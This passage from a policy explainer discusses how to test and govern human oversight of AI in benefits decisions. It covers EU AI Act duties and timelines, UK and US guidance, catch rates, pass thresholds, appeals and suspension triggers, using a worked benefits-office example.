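The limits are value judgements, just as the weights are. Schwartz and colleagues observe that benchmarks rarely define what counts as adequate for a particular policy, so the office can't take its 3% limit from the provider. Under a minimum standard, a system at 2.9% also passes while one at 3.1% fails, though hardly any claimant would notice the difference. Each extra test gives a good system another chance to fail by chance. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 59% chance of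 passing them all. The office should therefore reserve minimum standards for the few harms it won't accept in exchange for gains elsewhere, and collect more cases when a result is too close to the limit to be sure.

If several options pass, the office can use a cost function to choose between them. The function can combine wrong payments, staff time and delays, provided the office has stated what each is worth and measured them all on final decisions from the same workflow. It shouldn't include the model's benchmark score, calibration or the catch rate. These affect claimants through the final decisions, so including them would count the same errors twice. The office still needs them to find out why the total has risen, because a low catch rate and a less accurate AI need different remedies.

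The office should also report the total's uncertainty and the weight at which the choice would change.

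## How do laws and official guidance use this evidence?

The benefits office had to choose its own limits, such as wrongly refusing no more than 3% of claims. Laws and official guidance in Europe, the UK and the US call for testing and human oversight of AI in consequential decisions, but they seldom specify what share of the AI's errors reviewers should catch or how to measure that share.

### What the EU requires

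The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies many of its duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these systems, including tools for deciding on benefits, jobs, education and credit. An organisation can't avoid the duties by having a person make the final decision. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) cites draft European Commission guidelines confirming that a high-risk system stays in that class even when people are involved.

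Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
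- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Being aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily reduce it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had trained in evaluating AI output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also points out that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly. The provider must enable awareness, but the deployer mostly controls the workloads and targets that encourage over-reliance.

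Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 1% of them. If both were misled by the same resemblances, they could both confirm as many as 10%. The article doesn't require the deployer to record how often the two disagree, although this record would help to show how much the second check adds.

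The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's own duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

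Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Some appeals take longer, so an office that deleted its logs after six months could lose the record before it learned which answer was right. The duty also doesn't cover a reviewer's first judgement if the office records it in separate case software.

After launch, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, deployers "may" supply some of that data. The provider will rarely see final decisions or appeals unless deployers share them, so the benefits office should specify in its contract what it will send.

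### When the duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the date. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, the articles will apply from 2 August 2028.

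If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender using an unchanged system has no such deadline. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a lender could buy one in 2029 and still be exempt. Providers update AI often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

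### Which kinds of evidence the Act covers

In her analysis of official documents, Yorke notes that providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and must declare accuracy in the instructions for use. Together with Articles 14 and 26, these duties cover the four kinds of evidence unevenly:

| Evidence | What the Act requires | What these provisions leave open |
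|---|---|---|
| Expert judgement of outputs | Testing against predefined metrics; declared accuracy | Whether experts mark the outputs, and what score is good enough |
| Human disagreement | Overseers able to override the system | Counting overrides, checking whether they were right, measuring agreement between experts |
| Location of uncertainty | Overseers able to understand the system's limits and spot anomalies | Calibration, and which cases a person should check |
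| Over-reliance | Overseers able to stay aware of it | Measuring it, or keeping it below any level |

The provider therefore has to report something like the AI's accuracy, but these provisions don't expressly require anyone to measure the catch rate or the wrong-override rate. A regulator could still argue that they imply this requirement, because Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", and a provider would probably struggle to demonstrate this without testing whether people notice the system's mistakes.

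More detail should come from the Commission guidelines that the amended Act provides for on both articles, and from a standard on human oversight that European standards bodies are drafting. Public comments on the draft standard closed on 7 October 2026, according to the German standards institute's listing, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The standard is intended primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it may be less useful to an office that wants to test its own caseworkers.

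### Testing expected, pass marks left open

Yorke compared 19 UK documents and 18 EU ones, including laws, guidance and audit guides. Both groups require or recommend testing before use, monitoring, retesting after changes and human review where the stakes are high. They mostly leave organisations to choose the reference answers, the measures and the acceptable level.

The UK documents and the AI Act differ mainly in who makes those choices. In the UK documents, the public body using the AI usually makes them. Under the AI Act, the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, and for many Annex III systems it also assesses whether its own product complies. A public body that builds a tool on a purchased model and puts it into service under its own name can be both provider and deployer. It then chooses the metrics and thresholds for its own tool and relies on the results.

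Some guidance is quite specific. The UK's testing framework recommends checking whether non-technical users can spot hallucinations, and testing the mechanisms for overriding the AI and handing over to a person. A guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. But Yorke found that the relevant passages don't address a problem in her experiment, where leaving out disputed questions made the AI look more accurate. They also don't consistently recommend that organisations report errors shared by several versions of a system.

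A good argument for leaving these choices to organisations is that a hospital and a benefits office need different measures. A regulator that required the same catch rate of both would probably set it wrongly for at least one. Yorke accepts this, but argues that organisations should have to justify their choices with evidence and let others examine them. She analysed what the documents ask for, not what organisations do. She coded the passages with AI help and checked every entry herself, but reports no measure of agreement with a second human coder.

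### A pass mark of 80%

Yorke reports that the UK testing framework gives an example threshold of more than 80% of sampled outputs that reviewers judge acceptable. The threshold isn't binding, and CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a government blog post, describes the framework as a shared baseline that departments can adapt.

A figure like this might suit a tool that drafts meeting notes, but it would be too low for the benefits office. An AI that gave the right advice on 81% of claims would pass. With reviewers who catch 60% of errors and spoil 2% of right answers, final accuracy would be

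0.81 × 0.98 + 0.19 × 0.60 = 0.908

That is 90.8%, worse than the 92% that caseworkers achieve without AI.

Deferential reviewers make the threshold easier to pass, because they may accept outputs that are wrong. The reviewers in the over-reliance example accepted 76% of wrong recommendations. If they also accepted every right one, they would approve 90.4% of the outputs of an AI that was right only 60% of the time (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.76 = 0.904).

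The threshold also means little without a sample size. If reviewers accept 41 of 50 outputs (82%), the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. The threshold also treats a clumsy sentence the same as a wrongly refused claim, and it doesn't show whether the unacceptable outputs are concentrated in one group of claimants.

The rest of the framework, set out in Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), covers some of these gaps. The paper calls for separate tests of fairness and safety and more exhaustive testing of high-risk systems. It also warns that staff who serve as a safety backstop may lose the skills they need.

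The guidance recommends that organisations be able to measure the override rate, and says a high rate may indicate a lack of trust or a poor model. It does not give a similar warning about low rates. Poland's override rate of 0.58% would therefore not have prompted concern under this guidance, although counsellors were approving profiles that many job centres considered useless.

### US agencies and medical devices

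In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before launch, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, training for the people who use the system, human oversight and a route of appeal. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Like the AI Act, the memorandum doesn't set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch.

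Medical-device regulators come closer to asking for that kind of evidence. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One principle is that developers should focus on how well the human and the AI perform together, rather than on the model alone.

The FDA applies this approach to software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. Its guidance describes studies in which several doctors read the same images with and without the software. The benefits office would similarly compare caseworkers' accuracy alone (92%) with their accuracy using AI (94.2%).

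These studies are also limited because they often use image sets with far more disease than doctors normally see, and because the doctors know that no patient depends on their answers. An average improvement can also hide over-reliance, as it did in the benefits office. To detect it, a regulator would have to ask for results on the images where the software was wrong.

### Should oversight have to prove itself first?

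Much official guidance assumes that oversight by a suitable person makes AI safer. In its *AI Playbook Posters*, for example, the UK Government tells public bodies to "make sure a trained and qualified person reviews outputs". Green (2022), the published version of the paper that found no standard for meaningful oversight, argues that people often can't do what oversight policies expect of them. The policies then create "a false sense of security", because an agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that somebody will correct its mistakes. When nobody does, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility.

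Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

In the first stage, the benefits office would have to show that its caseworkers catch 60% of errors, instead of pointing out that they have an override button. The second stage would raise questions that no test can settle, such as how many wrong refusals are tolerable.

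Some of the evidence, such as the rate of very rare errors, doesn't exist before launch, so agencies that had to prove everything first could never begin. A workable version of Green's proposal would require test results before a limited launch and better results before each expansion.

Oversight also has purposes that the catch rate doesn't measure. In the UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, accountability includes governance, oversight and routes to challenge decisions. A claimant who was refused because of her son's payslip needs someone who will listen to her explanation, has the power to change the decision and can give reasons for it. That person would be valuable even if reviewers caught none of the AI's errors beforehand. The AI Act supports this role by giving people a right to complain and, for certain decisions, a right to an explanation.

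This is a good reason to require that people be able to reach a human, but it doesn't answer Green's objection to relying on routine review for accuracy. Suppose that 20 of the office's 1,000 claimants are wrongly refused, half of them appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed. Appeals would correct 8 of the 20 refusals, and the other 12 claimants would go without money they were entitled to. Those who don't appeal may be the ones who are ill or don't understand the letter. The office should therefore measure routine review by its catch rate, and separately measure the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, how long they wait and how many succeed.

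### Setting conditions for use

Under the UK testing framework, a test can end with a recommendation to proceed, to proceed with conditions, or to do more work first. Some conditions are minimum standards, such as the office's minimum of 92% for final accuracy.

Other conditions can restrict use to the cases the evidence covers. The office might allow AI advice on claims that depend only on income and savings. It could exclude claims from terminally ill people, on which the advice was often wrong, and claims that depend on what "regularly" means. For recent arrivals, whose claims the AI gets wrong more often than its confidence suggests, it could require caseworkers to make their own judgement before they see the advice. The office should widen the permitted use only after good results on the new type of claim. Completing a set number of cases, which is how Utah's prescription pilot defines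 its phases, should not be enough.

The office also needs triggers for suspension. The EU duty to suspend applies when a deployer has "reason to consider" that a system may present a risk, which leaves room for argument while errors accumulate. In the UK documents, Yorke found pausing or stopping a tool mainly in guidance and not in binding rules. A numerical trigger is easier to act on, but it will sometimes go off by chance. Suppose the office rechecks 150 random decisions every three months and normally gets 5.8% wrong:

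| True error rate | Wrong decisions expected in 150 | Chance of finding 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8%, as normal | 9 | 3% |
| 11.6%, doubled | 17 | 77% |

If 15 wrong decisions triggered suspension, the office would have about a one in five chance over two years of suspending a system that hadn't changed. It would also miss a doubling of the error rate in about a quarter of its checks. Instead, it could respond to 15 wrong decisions by rechecking another 150 decisions within days, and suspend the system if the second sample is also poor. If even one error causes irreversible harm, the office should suspend the system immediately while it finds out how the error happened.

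The office could also stop using the advice before it finds wrong decisions, if the provider changes the model without notice, if reviewers catch too few seeded errors, or if staff shortages leave them too little time to read the files. If the override rate falls suddenly, the office should recheck accepted claims.

A trigger is useful only if the office can manage without the AI. The UK framework recommends measuring the time from the decision to shut a system down until it is fully off. The benefits office should also test how many claims its caseworkers can decide unaided, and how accurately. If caseworkers have lost skill or are too few, managers will be reluctant to suspend even a failing system, because claimants would then wait weeks for their money.

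Yorke proposes a short assurance record that could combine these conditions. It would identify the intended use, the version tested, the cases included and left out, the results, the review rule, the person responsible for the assessment, the triggers for further action and anything that hasn't been tested. The office could add the results it would need before restarting a suspended system, including those from a new test of the corrected version with its own reviewers. No one has yet tested whether using the record improves decisions.
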